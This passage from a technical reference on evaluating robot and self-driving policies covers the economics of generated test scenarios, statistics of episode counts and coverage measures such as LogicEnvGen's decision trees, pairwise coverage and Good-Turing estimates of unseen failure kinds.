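California's records come closer because they concern self-driving vehicles. But they cover only collisions, not near misses, and come only from places where companies already drive these vehicles. Some of the reports would also be easy tests for a driving policy. Elmaaroufi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car hit from behind while legally stopped.

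Driving tests can also be generated from traffic rules, without waiting for a crash. TARGET, a 2023 system that Safa and colleagues extended, uses a language model to turn a rule into a scenario, then searches the map for a suitable road. A rule that drivers must give way to pedestrians specifies what the car should do, but not what makes this difficult, such as a van blocking the driver's view. Legal language is also hard to turn into an exact check, and Safa and colleagues name it as a main source of their remaining errors. UN regulations are more specific, and *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* mentions a car manufacturer that used one to derive logical scenarios for a lane-keeping system.

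Rules may be more useful for judging an episode than for generating one. *ScenicRules* arranges formal driving rules by priority, so a car that crosses a lane marking to avoid a pedestrian can score better than one that stays in its lane and hits the pedestrian. A simple count of violations would not guarantee this.

### Operational design domains and unknown hazards

Safety standards let testers measure coverage against the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a manufacturer intends a vehicle to drive itself. If the ODD is city streets up to 50 km/h, by day and night, without snow, the tests can leave out snow but must include the pedestrian and the van at night. A generator can omit the night scenario without reporting an error. If the description doesn't indicate the weather or time, Chat2Scenic defaults to a clear noon, and the sentence about the van mentions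 neither.

The ODD also determines which words a functional scenario needs. Menzel and colleagues note that a motorway system requires terms for weather, while a system that parks cars in a garage may not. Even with a complete vocabulary, testers still have to decide how many values to test. Menzel and colleagues discuss a method that combines representative and boundary values, but say it lacks a way to determine meaningful coverage. They also consider a complete set of requirements impossible for highly automated vehicles.

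ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, addresses this incompleteness. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for instance because a camera can't make out a pedestrian against low sun, while the older ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Under the standard, developers should reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level and shrink the set of unknown ones.

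No one can directly measure how many unknown hazards remain, and a long run of tests without a new kind of failure is weaker evidence than it seems that few are left. In tests of Apollo, AV-Fuzzer found its last type of collision after 594 simulations and no new type in the next 800. LeGEND, starting from different descriptions, found several more types in the same number of simulations, the last of them 46 runs before the end.

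## How much labour and computing a generated batch saves

A batch costs money at five steps: someone writes the command and sets up the generator, software generates the scenarios, people check them, computers run the episodes, and people investigate the failures. Generation replaces most of the work of building scenarios by hand. Running the episodes costs the same either way, but checking scenarios and investigating failures can take longer because people have to find mistakes in scenes they didn't build.

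For $n$ usable scenarios, the two methods cost roughly

$$C_{\text{hand}} = n\,(b + r + v_h), \qquad C_{\text{gen}} = F + n\left(\frac{g + c}{q} + r + v_g\right).$$

Here $b$ is the labour and computing needed to build and check one scenario by hand, $r$ the amount needed to run it, and $v_h$ the amount needed to review its failures. For a generated batch, $F$ is the one-off amount needed to write the command, set up the generator and measure how often its judge errs. Generating one scenario takes $g$, and a person's check takes $c$. The share of generated scenarios that are usable is $q$, and the formula divides by it because discarded scenarios also use labour and computing. Reviewing a generated scenario's failures takes a different amount, $v_g$, because more of them will turn out to be caused by the scenario itself.

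The generator pays for itself once $n$ exceeds

$$n^* = \frac{F}{b - \dfrac{g+c}{q} - (v_g - v_h)}.$$

The running cost cancels out. If the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, the generator never pays for itself.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose labour costs $60 an hour, so that a minute costs a dollar. Generating a scenario costs $4, checking it takes eight minutes, and three quarters of the scenarios are usable. All the figures in this table are invented:

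| Cost | By hand | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Command and set-up, once | none | $2,400 |
| Building or generating, per usable scenario | $50.00 | $5.33 |
| Checking | $10.00 | $10.67 |
| Running | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Reviewing failures | $5.00 | $9.00 |
| Total per usable scenario | $66.00 | $26.00 |

The generator breaks even at 2,400 / (66 − 26) = 60 scenarios. The twelve mug scenarios would cost $792 by hand and $2,712 with the generator. A thousand scenarios would cost $66,000 by hand and $28,400 with the generator, a saving of 57%. But the bill for checking and reviewing would rise from $15,000 to about $19,700, and from 23% of the total to 69%. (Calculations in this section that name no source are this reference's own.)

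The break-even point depends heavily on what the scenarios would have cost by hand. Someone who has already built one mug scenario can adapt it fairly quickly, because the others use the same kitchen. If building and checking each one by hand took only 20 minutes, it would cost $26, the same as a generated one, and the tester would never recover the $2,400. A generator is therefore a better investment when the scenarios need many different kitchens than when they all use the same one.

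### Measured times and prices

Yang and colleagues say that reconstructing a real place from images takes about an hour per scene in PolaRiS. The process starts with a video from a camera that also records depth. Software then calibrates the camera, reconstructs the scene, extracts surfaces for the physics engine, separates the objects and adds their physical properties. Yang and colleagues say their own system, RoboLab, produces scenes and tasks "within minutes rather than hours".

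That comparison somewhat favours RoboLab. RoboLab starts with a catalogue of about 300 objects, most of whose shapes came from existing datasets, and its generation time doesn't include the review that Yang and colleagues ask users to carry out. Its generated tabletops also resemble no particular place, whereas a reconstruction shows how a robot might do in one actual kitchen.

Not all of RoboLab's speed comes from the language model. NVIDIA says a person can also place library objects in a scene and write an instruction in minutes, so for a simple tabletop $b$ may be far below the $60 in the example. The language model saves more when the tester wants hundreds of scenes or when each scene contains dozens of objects.

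SceneSmith, which builds whole rooms, has the most detailed price list. Pfaff and colleagues measured 179 single rooms, generating 25 at a time on eight GPUs (graphics processors, which also do most of the computing for AI models):

| Version | Mean cost | Cost range | Mean time | Objects per room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | $13.98 | $4.59–$101.93 | 3 h 26 min | 71.1 |
| Without the critic | $4.24 | $1.73–$22.70 | 1 h 40 min | 54.0 |
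| Without images of the room | $9.62 | $3.94–$75.56 | 2 h 10 min | 69.7 |
| Without memory of earlier attempts | $16.41 | $5.56–$96.62 | 4 h 14 min | 78.9 |

At these rates, a thousand rooms would cost about $14,000 and take the eight GPUs nearly six days. The prices appear to exclude the GPUs, since the agents' language model calls account for the whole $13.98.

Removing the critic cuts the cost of a room by 70%, although the critic's own calls cost only $2.79 per room. Most of the remaining saving comes from the designer, which accounts for $10.61 in the full system and has much less to do without revision requests. Removing memory raises the cost of a room by 17%, because the agents retry things that have already failed.

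For testing, the cheaper version without the critic often looks like the better buy. A budget of $1,000 pays for about 235 of its rooms or 71 from the full system, and Pfaff and colleagues found no clear difference in how realistic people thought the rooms were. The full system's extra clutter matters if the policy tends to fail in crowded scenes, and a tester could buy a smaller number of its rooms to test for that.

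Companies quote much higher speeds. Gasgoo's *UBTECH Launches Thinker-Sim Embodied AI Simulation Platform* (2026) relays claims from UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, that its platform renders 67.3% faster, that visual workflows cover over 90% of target scenarios without code, and that one machine with eight GPUs produces 390 hours of synthetic data a day. The article gives no baseline for the 67.3%. The 390 hours equal about two hours of data per GPU for every hour of computing. This is training data, which needs no verdict on whether the robot succeeded. The claim that Genie Sim generates thousands of scenes within minutes also comes from its developers, and drawing random scenes from a finished program takes far less work than designing a new room.

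### The work that stays with people

Even by the generating model's own assessment, about 195 of RoboLab's 812 generated tasks need repairing or discarding. A person who doesn't trust that assessment has to read all 812 to find the faulty ones, which takes 27 hours at two minutes each.

Checking whole episodes takes longer. If the 19,776 recordings behind *LIBERO-Pro2.0* lasted half a minute each, the team spent about 165 hours watching them, even though the tasks were variations on scenes that already worked.

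Some companies say that software can do this checking too. Einsia AI (2026) announced RoboUniverse-10K, a set of 10,807 simulated environments that coding agents built from videos of real robots. The agents also write a reference solution for each task, and a separate agent rejects environments in which objects pass through each other or the success check accepts a failure. These are the company's claims, and most of the environments are for training, but reference solutions would be useful for testing as well. If the solution works in the simulator without exploiting a flaw, the task is possible, so a person no longer has to judge that by eye, though they still have to judge whether it is the task the tester wanted.

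When scenarios are easy to generate, testing also produces more failures than anyone can easily study. The policy π0.5 failed 72% of its RoboLab episodes. At that rate, a thousand scenarios run ten times each would give 7,200 failed episodes, and reviewing each for one minute would take 120 hours. NVIDIA says RoboLab's dashboard takes the user straight to the frame where the robot dropped something or grasped the wrong object. This shortens each review, but somebody still has to work out which failures share a cause.

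A tester can save time by checking only a sample of the scenarios before the run and reviewing the others only if the robot fails them. This catches impossible scenarios but misses ones that are too easy, such as one that counts a mug as placed while it is still in the gripper, because the robot passes them and the tester doesn't review passes.

### Running different scenes side by side

A GPU is fast because it performs the same calculation on many sets of numbers at once. Simulators can therefore hold many environments in the GPU's memory and advance them together in small time steps. Simulating a falling mug in a thousand copies of a kitchen can then take little more time than simulating it in a few. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a widely available simulator that handles both physics and camera images this way.

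The calculation is simplest when all the environments have the same structure. NVIDIA built Isaac Lab-Arena, an open-source framework for testing policies, on top of Isaac Lab, and said it could test a policy in thousands of parallel environments. Its first release supported only "homogeneous parallel environments (with parameter variations)". A tester could run one kitchen with the mug in a thousand positions at once, but a kitchen with different objects needed a separate run.

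This restriction makes a varied batch much slower to run. Suppose a GPU has room for 100 environments, an episode takes 30 seconds, and the tester wants ten episodes in each of 1,000 different scenes. If all the environments in a run must be copies of one scene, each run fills only ten of the 100 places, and the batch needs 1,000 runs, or 8.3 hours. If different scenes can run together, it needs 100 runs, or 50 minutes. Neither figure includes the time to load the scenes.

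Version 0.2 relaxed the restriction. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the parallel environments can contain different objects, and a tester can spread an evaluation across several GPUs. The release also added a solver that places objects using relations such as "on" and "next to". But NVIDIA warned that the performance of this alpha version was not yet ready for production-scale work. NVIDIA still planned to add more variety between parallel environments and to generate scenes and tasks from a prompt.

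NVIDIA now goes further on its product page for the framework, advertising "thousands of varied simulation environments in parallel" across GPUs and machines. It also says that agents can build long tasks and that GPU acceleration cuts evaluation "from days to under an hour". These are a vendor's claims, and the time saved depends partly on how many GPUs the customer pays for. Ten machines finish sooner than one but use about as much computing in total, whereas filling the empty places on a GPU reduces the total.

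The policy can also be the slow part. RoboLab runs several environments in parallel and, as Yang and colleagues describe it, sends their observations to a policy on a separate server. A large VLA has to compute a movement for the robot in each environment, so beyond some number of environments, a faster simulator won't shorten the run. Running fewer scenarios reduces the work for both the simulator and the policy, and LogicEnvGen saves simulation time by removing redundant scenarios.

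### What more episodes buy

Running more episodes makes the estimate of a policy's success rate more precise, but with diminishing returns. In NVIDIA's example, a policy succeeds in 90% of its episodes. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 80.5% to 95.9% after 70 episodes and 88.0% to 91.8% after 1,030. NVIDIA calculates these intervals with the Clopper-Pearson method, which excludes any true rate that would produce a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time.

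Fifteen times as much computing made the interval about a quarter as wide. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the width takes four times as many episodes.

Measuring success on a single task takes far more episodes than most benchmarks run. RoboLab's published results use ten episodes per task, which gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way for a policy that succeeds half the time. Yang and colleagues therefore report combined results and recommend at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about single tasks or for differences below ten points. For their 120 tasks, this would raise the total from 1,200 episodes to 12,000 per policy. Even 100 is low for comparing two policies on one task. A tester needs nearly 400 independent episodes of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference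 between true success rates of 50% and 60%.

A batch with no failures at all still doesn't prove a failure rate of zero. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

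By what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees 1,000 successes in a row can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A household robot with a failure rate of 0.3% that loads one mug a day would fail about once a year. The limit holds only for the mix of scenarios in the batch, and it assumes that the judge never marks a failure as a success. If the judge does so for 24% of failures, as Guardian did on its developers' test sets, the limit rises to about 0.4%.

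### Why fifty variants of a kitchen are not fifty tests

These formulas treat episodes as independent, but generated episodes often aren't. If the robot's arm can't easily reach the dishwasher in one kitchen, the robot will tend to fail there with every mug. A generator that varies only the mug in that kitchen produces many episodes with nearly the same outcome.

The usual correction gives the number of independent scenarios that would be equally informative:

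$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}.$$

Here $n$ is the total number of scenarios, $m$ is the number of variants of each scene, and $r$ is now the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same scene. Each variant counts as a separate test if $r$ is 0, but if $r$ is 1, all the variants of a scene pass or fail together and count as a single test.

Suppose a batch of 1,000 scenarios contains 50 variants of each of 20 scenes, and results from the same scene have a correlation of 0.2. Dividing 1,000 by 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 shows that the batch gives about as much information as 93 independent scenarios. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, the margin of error is then about six percentage points, instead of about two for 1,000 independent scenarios. If the batch contains no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3%, ten times the 0.3% obtained by applying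 the rule of three to all 1,000.

More variants hardly help. With 20 scenes and a correlation of 0.2, even a million variants are worth no more than 20 / 0.2 = 100 independent scenarios. New scenes help much more, but they are also what the tester pays for. The next table assumes SceneSmith's price of about $14 a room and counts the variants as free:

| Scenes | Variants of each | Independent scenarios it is worth | Cost of the scenes |
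|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 93 | $280 |
| 100 | 10 | 357 | $1,400 |
| 200 | 5 | 556 | $2,800 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | $14,000 |

Going from 20 scenes to 200 makes the batch six times as informative for ten times the price, with the same number of episodes. Going from 200 scenes to 1,000 costs another $11,200 and less than doubles the information. The best mix of scenes and variants depends on how correlated results are within a scene. The tester can estimate this correlation from a pilot run by comparing how much success rates vary between scenes with the variation expected by chance. Repeated episodes of one scenario also count as variants, and their results are usually more correlated because nothing in the scene changes.

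This discount applies when the tester wants to know how the robot will do in kitchens in general. It doesn't apply when the tester cares only about these 20 kitchens, perhaps because they belong to the first 20 customers, since that tester needs more variants of each kitchen.

### SceneSmith's comparison of two policies

Developers often want to know which of two policies is better. Running both in the same scenes makes the comparison more efficient, because a problem with a scene, such as an unreachable dishwasher, counts against both. Pfaff and colleagues compared two policies this way in 100 SceneSmith scenes. They had weakened one of them by removing the extra clearance it kept from obstacles and the limits on gripper speed that made it less likely to drop things.

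| Task | Ordinary policy | Weakened policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit from a bowl to a plate | 3 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Coke can from a shelf to a table | 6 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Cup from the floor to a sink | 4 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Water bottle from the kitchen to the living room | 3 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Total | 16 of 100 | 12 of 100 |

Pfaff and colleagues conclude that their system can detect meaningful differences in policy quality. The numbers are too small to support that.

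When two policies run in the same scenes, only the scenes where one succeeds and the other fails help to tell them apart. The totals differ by four, so there must be at least four such scenes. The result most favourable to Pfaff and colleagues is that there were exactly four and the ordinary policy won them all. If the two policies were really equally good, each of those scenes would be a coin toss, and the chance that all four went the same way would be

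$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125.$$

That is well above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test could be justified by arguing that a deliberately weakened policy can only do worse, but it would still give 0.0625, which is too high. The evidence is weaker if each policy succeeds in some scenes where the other fails. With ten such scenes for the ordinary policy and six for the weakened one, $p$ would be about 0.45.

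The weakened policy may well be worse, since its designers weakened it on purpose, but two equal policies could easily have produced the same result. A developer who doesn't know in advance which policy is better therefore couldn't rely on this result. The judge's 99.7% agreement with people doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because even perfect verdicts on 100 scenes would leave it unchanged.

In the best case, six scenes that all favoured one policy would have been enough for a statistically significant difference, with $p$ at about 0.03. If four scenes in every hundred favoured that policy and none favoured the other, getting six would take about 150 scenes, which would cost $2,100 at SceneSmith's average price for a room. If ten in every hundred favoured one policy and six favoured the other, reaching significance would take about 385 scenes and cost about $5,400.

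Most of the scenes were also too hard for the policies. The ordinary policy failed in 84 of them, and in the best case the weakened one failed in the same 84, so most of the money went on scenes that couldn't distinguish the two policies. Easier scenes would have given more information for the same price. Partial scores like RoboLab's might have done so too, since they can show that one policy regularly gets the cup as far as the sink while the other drops it on the way.

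## Measuring what a batch of scenarios covers

Coverage is the share of a stated set of conditions that a batch of scenarios contains, so the tester has to write down the set first. The mug test has seven values: two for the door, three for the mug's place and two for its contents. A generator could make a thousand kitchens with different tiles, lighting and mugs, but leave the door open and the mug empty on the counter in all of them. That batch wouldn't test a closed door, a mug in the sink or a full mug. It would cover three of the seven values, or 43%, the same as a single kitchen from the batch. It might still cover 100% of a list of tile colours, because the score depends on the set the tester chooses.

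### Comparing the descriptions

An early way to measure variety needed no such list. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, converted the descriptions of generated tasks into embeddings and scored how little they resembled one another:

$$\text{div} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} e_i^{\top}e_j\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $e_i$ is the embedding of task $i$, and $e_i^{\top}e_j$ is the similarity of two tasks. The formula averages each task's similarity to all the others, takes the logarithm and reverses the sign, so a more varied set scores higher. The score would be 0.11 if every pair had a similarity of 0.9, and 0.69 if every pair had a similarity of 0.5.

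Chen and colleagues scored three systems that generate robot tasks for training, using four language models to produce the embeddings:

| System | MiniLM | Mpnet | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.2-90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| RoboGen | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| BBSEA | 1.28 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

GenSim ranked last for diversity with MiniLM but first with Llama-3.2-90B, even though it generates only tabletop pick-and-place tasks. RoboGen supports many more types of task, and Chen and colleagues attribute its low scores to vague descriptions. They conclude that comparing texts does not reliably measure task diversity.

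For a tester, the score also gives weight to the wrong differences. "An empty mug stands on the counter" and "a full mug stands on the counter" differ by one word and will have similar embeddings, though a policy may pass one test and fail the other. Long descriptions of a farmhouse kitchen and a steel-fitted kitchen will have very different embeddings even if the robot's job is the same in both.

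Chen and colleagues tried a second measure, based on movement. They trained a world model on 10, 20 or 40 recorded episodes of each task and tested how well it predicted all 40. Varied movements are hard to predict from a few examples, so they produce large errors at first. After ten episodes, the error was 561.6 for BBSEA's tabletop tasks and only 16.2 for RoboGen's, because every RoboGen episode of a given task began from the same state. Comparing texts couldn't have revealed this. But a tester would have to run the policy in every scene to use this measure. Anything unpredictable, such as a tin that rolls away, also raises the score whether or not it matters to the task, and the score doesn't show which conditions are missing.

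### LogicEnvGen's decision trees

*LogicEnvGen* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the list before it builds any scenes. It is designed for tasks in which the right action depends on what the robot finds. In one example, a robot has to tidy a living-room floor by putting dolls in a red box, other toys in a white box and books on the sofa. The robot should clean a stain with wet wipes if there are any on the table, and otherwise with a mop.

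A language model first splits the task into subtasks that don't depend on one another. For each subtask, it identifies the uncertain facts that would change what the robot should do, and arranges them in a decision tree:

```
toy on the floor?    yes -> which kind?  doll  -> red box

other -> white box
                     no  -> do nothing
book on the floor?   yes -> sofa
                     no  -> do nothing
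wipes on the table?  yes -> clean with wipes
                     no  -> clean with mop
```

Software checks whether the trees' syntax is valid, whether two subtasks share an uncertain fact, and whether every question concerns a fact on the list. If a check fails, the model revises the plan.

A decision path is a route from a tree's first question to an action. The three trees have 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 paths. Taking one path from each tree gives a complete situation, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 situations. As subtasks are added, the number of situations grows much faster than the number of paths. Ten subtasks with two paths each have 20 paths but 1,024 situations.

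LogicEnvGen therefore selects a few situations that together contain every path. Its algorithm goes through the full list once and keeps a pool of the paths it has covered so far:

1. If none of a situation's paths are in the pool, select the situation and add its paths to the pool.
2. If only some of its paths are new, set the situation aside.
3. If none of its paths are new, discard it.
4. At the end of the list, go through the situations set aside and select any that still add a path.

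In an example from Wang and colleagues, this reduces 12 situations to 4. One subtask with four paths and another with three would give these numbers, because the first three selections share no paths and a fourth covers the remaining path. The living room needs only three situations because its largest tree has three paths.

The system then builds one environment for each selected situation. It uses a constraint solver, as Holodeck does, to turn the language model's relations between objects into positions. If no layout satisfies every relation, the system drops the less important ones first, mainly those that involve objects added for realism, so it is less likely to lose the relation the scenario was meant to test.

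Wang and colleagues define the logical diversity of a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ as

$$LD(\mathcal{E}) = \frac{|\mathcal{C}_{\mathcal{E}}|}{|\mathcal{C}_{\text{total}}|}.$$

$\mathcal{C}_{\text{total}}$ contains every possible value of every variable that affects how the task should be done, and $\mathcal{C}_{\mathcal{E}}$ contains the values that appear in at least one environment. For the mug, $\mathcal{C}_{\text{total}}$ has 7 values. Coverage in the experiments is based on decision paths instead, which is slightly stricter because one path can combine two answers, such as "there is a toy" and "it is a doll".

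### How many planted errors the scenes revealed

Coverage is useful only if it helps to find faults. Wang and colleagues tested whether it does on 50 household tasks, each with one correct policy and three faulty ones. This gave them 150 seeded faults, which are errors put into a policy on purpose. The policies were behaviour trees, programs that check conditions and choose actions. One faulty policy put a toy in the box without picking it up first, another picked up the doll but never put it away, and a third had no plan for a table without wipes.

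An environment counted as valid only if the correct policy passed in it, and only valid environments counted toward the number of faults found. People who checked 110 environments without knowing the automatic verdict agreed with it on 109.

LogicEnvGen had four competitors. Holodeck and I-Design built rooms from the task description. A third method asked the language model to reason step by step and then design several environments. The fourth was Intent Factored Generation (IFG), which samples a situation before writing the environment. These are the results with the language model DeepSeek-v3.2:

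| Method | Paths covered | Valid environments | Faults revealed | Simulation time per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holodeck | 37.1% | 74.0% | 24.7% | 15 min |
| I-Design | 37.1% | 64.0% | 20.7% | 14 min |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 73.1% | 84.5% | 66.0% | 36 min |
| IFG | 91.8% | 90.3% | 89.3% | 98 min |
| LogicEnvGen | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 51 min |

The comparison with Holodeck is less impressive than it looks. Holodeck and I-Design covered exactly the same share of paths with all three language models in the study, and their simulations were short, so they probably built only one room per task. One room can contain only one path from each tree, which in the living room would be three of seven paths, or 43%.

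To make the comparison fairer, Wang and colleagues also gave Holodeck the situations that LogicEnvGen had selected. Holodeck's coverage rose to 87.9%, and the share of faults it revealed rose to 79.3%. Listing the situations therefore accounts for about 55 of the 68 percentage points between the two systems. Holodeck also ignored some details, which explains part of the remaining gap. For example, it left out a kebab that the task required on a plate.

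IFG came closer to LogicEnvGen, revealing 134 of the 150 faults against LogicEnvGen's 139. The counts were 135 and 137 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 124 and 129 with Qwen2.5-72B. None of these differences is statistically significant. The largest gap is five faults, and even if LogicEnvGen had also found every fault IFG found, the coin-toss calculation used for SceneSmith's two policies would give $p = 0.0625$. LogicEnvGen has a clearer advantage in speed. IFG generated many repeated situations and, with DeepSeek, took nearly twice as long to check a policy.

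LogicEnvGen's scenes also passed all the physical checks, while IFG's pass rate was 11% on the checks for objects, such as whether they float or overlap. This hardly affected the fault counts, because the experiment ran the policies in a text-based simulator that doesn't compute physics. Many of IFG's scenes would probably have been unusable in a physics engine. A physics engine would also have allowed failures that this experiment couldn't produce, such as a robot taking the right actions in the right order but tipping a mug too far.

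The advantage of decision trees depends on the task. On EMMOE-100, a set of mostly simple sequences such as moving an apple from a table to a sofa, Holodeck covered 92% of the paths without a decision tree. But it revealed only 73% of the faults, and about a fifth of its environments were invalid. Invalid scenes may also explain why IFG with Qwen2.5-72B covered 93% of the paths but revealed only 83% of the faults. Testers should therefore calculate coverage from valid scenarios only.

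The coverage figures also depend on reference trees that people checked and corrected. A tester with a new command usually has only the generator's own tree, and a batch built from that tree will score close to 100% no matter what the tree leaves out. The two better models wrote correct plans about 94% to 95% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B did so 87% of the time.

### Every value, every pair

Suppose LogicEnvGen's algorithm goes through the twelve mug combinations, starting with the open door, the counter and the empty mug. It selects three:

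- door open, mug on the counter, empty;
- door closed, mug in the sink, full;
- door open, mug behind the box, empty.

All seven values appear, so logical diversity is 100%. But the robot might carry full mugs safely and reach around a box, yet spill when it has to do both because it tilts the mug to lift it over the box. It would still pass all three scenarios, since none of them has a full mug behind a box.

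Pairwise coverage measures this gap. It is the share of all possible pairs of values that appear together in at least one scenario. The mug example has 6 pairs of door and place, 4 of door and contents, and 6 of place and contents, or 16 in total. One scenario contains three pairs, so three scenarios contain at most 9 of the 16. The three scenarios above contain 8, because two of them have both an open door and an empty mug.

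Wang and colleagues published an example with the same gap. The task is similar to the living-room one, with a sofa pillow instead of the book, and LogicEnvGen built three rooms for it. The first has a doll but no pillow or wipes. The second has another kind of toy, a pillow and wipes, and the third has a pillow and wipes but no toy. These rooms also contain 8 of 16 pairs. A pillow is on the floor only when wipes are on the table, so a robot that mops straight over pillows would pass.

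Covering all the pairs in the mug example takes six scenarios:

| Door | Place of the mug | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| open | counter | empty |
| closed | counter | full |
| closed | sink | empty |
| open | sink | full |
| open | behind box | empty |
| closed | behind box | full |

Covering every pair takes at least six scenarios, because place and contents alone form six pairs. The robot that spills when it lifts a full mug over a box will now fail the last scenario. But if it spills only when the door is also open, perhaps because the open door leaves its arm less room, it will pass all six. That failure depends on three values, and only the full set of twelve scenarios contains every combination of three values.

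The idea extends to combinations of any size. For combinations of $t$ values,

$$t\text{-way coverage} = \frac{\text{combinations of } t \text{ values in the batch}}{\text{all possible combinations of } t \text{ values}}.$$

LogicEnvGen's formula is the case $t = 1$, and pairwise coverage is $t = 2$. The saving over trying everything is small for the mug but grows quickly with the number of factors. With ten factors that each have two values, there are 1,024 combinations. Two scenarios can cover every value, six can cover every pair, and twelve can cover every combination of three. (These are the smallest possible sets. Software that builds such sets may need a few more.)

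Some pairs are impossible, such as a full mug that is upside down. The tester should remove these from the denominator, or no batch will reach 100%. The tester also has to divide continuous quantities, such as the distance from the mug to the edge of the counter, into ranges. A batch can then cover "within 5 cm of the edge" without placing the mug 1 cm from it.

### When failures need a combination

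Wang and colleagues revealed 139 faults with their selection algorithm and 141 when they skipped it and built environments for the full list of situations. This small difference is weak evidence that combinations hardly matter, because they made the faulty policies by altering parts of a correct program. Such a fault is usually in one branch, so any scenario that reaches the branch can reveal it. The experiment therefore favoured a method that covers each path once.

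A neural network has no separate branch for full mugs, and changes to its input can interact. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, measured how often this happens. For 400 combinations of a LIBERO task and a starting state, they changed six things one at a time: the camera's position, the lighting, the robot's starting pose, the quality of its images, the accuracy of its movements and the wording of the instruction. Then they applied all six changes together.

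With the mildest changes, a VLA called VLA-JEPA failed 52 of the 400 combined tests. It had passed all six single tests in 39 of those cases (75%). Some of those 39 failures may be due to chance, since VLA-JEPA chooses its movements partly at random. OpenVLA-OFT doesn't choose movements at random, and with medium changes it failed 54 combined tests after passing all six single ones.

OpenVLA-OFT also passed 55 combined tests after failing at least one of the corresponding single tests. One change can apparently compensate for another. The two effects almost cancelled out, so the share of combined tests it passed was only 0.25 percentage points higher than the share of cases in which it passed all six single tests. A tester who compared only these shares would conclude that combining the changes made no difference, even though the outcome differed in 109 of 400 cases. Sawada and Kasahara therefore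 recommend comparing the results case by case.

Because they applied all six changes at once, their results don't show which two or three caused a failure. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes. If one change lowers a policy's success rate to 90% and another lowers it to 80%, independent effects would give 72% when both are present. Their results for pairs deviated strongly from such predictions. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) limits the number of tests by screening combinations first, then applying three selected ones to each of 270 base scenarios, for 810 tests.

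For a household robot, covering all pairs is a sensible minimum. The tester can then cover all three-way combinations of the factors most likely to interact physically, such as the mug's contents, nearby obstacles and the space for the arm. When a scenario fails, changing its values back one at a time helps show which combination caused the failure.

Covering a combination once may still not be enough. A robot that spills in 30% of its attempts to lift a full mug over a box will probably pass a single episode. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes a measure for machine-learning systems that estimates the total probability of conditions with fewer examples than a chosen threshold, including conditions with none.

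### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain

Coverage is always measured against a list that someone chose. A statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the failures found in a batch to estimate what the batch has missed.

Suppose people sort 200 failed episodes by cause, and 12 of them are the only example of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

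$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of failures. To see why this works, imagine shuffling the 200 failures and looking at the last one. It is new compared with the other 199 only if it is one of the 12 that have no match, which happens 6% of the time. The next failure should be new about as often. If the 200 failures came from 1,000 episodes, the chance that the next episode will show a new kind of failure is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

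*STADS* (2018) applied this estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many randomly altered inputs. In one example, the software was an image reader and the "kinds" were different paths through its code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million.

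The time since the last discovery would have suggested the opposite. After 12 hours, nearly 18 minutes had passed since the last new path was found, but after 24 hours, only 31 seconds had passed.

Another formula, called Chao1, estimates how many kinds exist in total:

$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of kinds seen so far and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. If the 200 failures fall into 30 kinds, 6 of which appeared exactly twice, about 12 kinds have not been seen yet. The tester has found about 71% of the kinds, but those kinds account for about 94% of failures.

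Chao1 can be quite inaccurate. Its estimate of the total number of paths in the image program fell from about 6,370 after 12 hours to 5,408 after a week. The fuzzer had therefore probably found about 91% of the paths in the first 12 hours, not the 78% implied by the earlier estimate.

The 6% figure is also uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound for the Good-Turing estimate that holds for any distribution of kinds of failure. With 200 failures and 95% confidence, the bound is 36 percentage points either way, and narrowing it to 5 points would take about 10,300 failures. The error is usually much smaller than this worst case; with 12 kinds seen once and 6 seen twice, a standard approximation gives a margin of about 5 points.

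The estimate also assumes that samples are independent, but variants of one kitchen are not. A failure peculiar to that kitchen can appear in every variant and so seem common. Too few kinds of failure will then be seen only once, and the estimate will be too low. Counting each kind of failure only once per kitchen can reduce this error.

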